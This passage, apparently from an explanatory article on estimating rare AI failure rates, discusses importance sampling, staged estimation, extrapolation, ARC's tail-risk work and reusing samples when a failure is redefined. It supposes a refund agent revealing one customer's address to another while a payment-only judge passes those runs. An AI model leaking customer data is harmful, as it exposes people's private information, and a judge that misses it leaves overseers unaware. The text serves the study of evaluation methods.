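All of these methods need someone to define the failure first. If the refund agent began to reveal one customer's address to another, a judge that checks only payments would pass those runs, and none of the methods would count them as failures. Even with a definition, importance sampling has to produce some failures, and staged estimation has to reach the last stage. Extrapolation can work without observed failures, but it still needs test requests of the kind that will eventually fail.

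The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that the space of possible inputs is too large to search for every catastrophic behaviour. The centre wants methods that estimate the probability of such behaviour without first finding an input that causes it. These methods would still need a definition of catastrophic behaviour.

Some old test runs remain useful if the operator later defines a new failure. Liu and colleagues prove that samples from their method also give estimates that are right on average for a new definition, because every continuation comes from the original model. When they widened their definition of a toxic story, reused samples gave estimates within about 14% of the reference rate. Samples from two importance-sampling methods gave estimates of only about 40% of the reference rate, because those methods had concentrated on the old definition.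 The new definition only lowered the threshold on the same toxicity score, a much smaller change than adding a new kind of failure. An operator who had saved complete traces could still search them for revealed addresses, but only after someone had thought to look for that failure.
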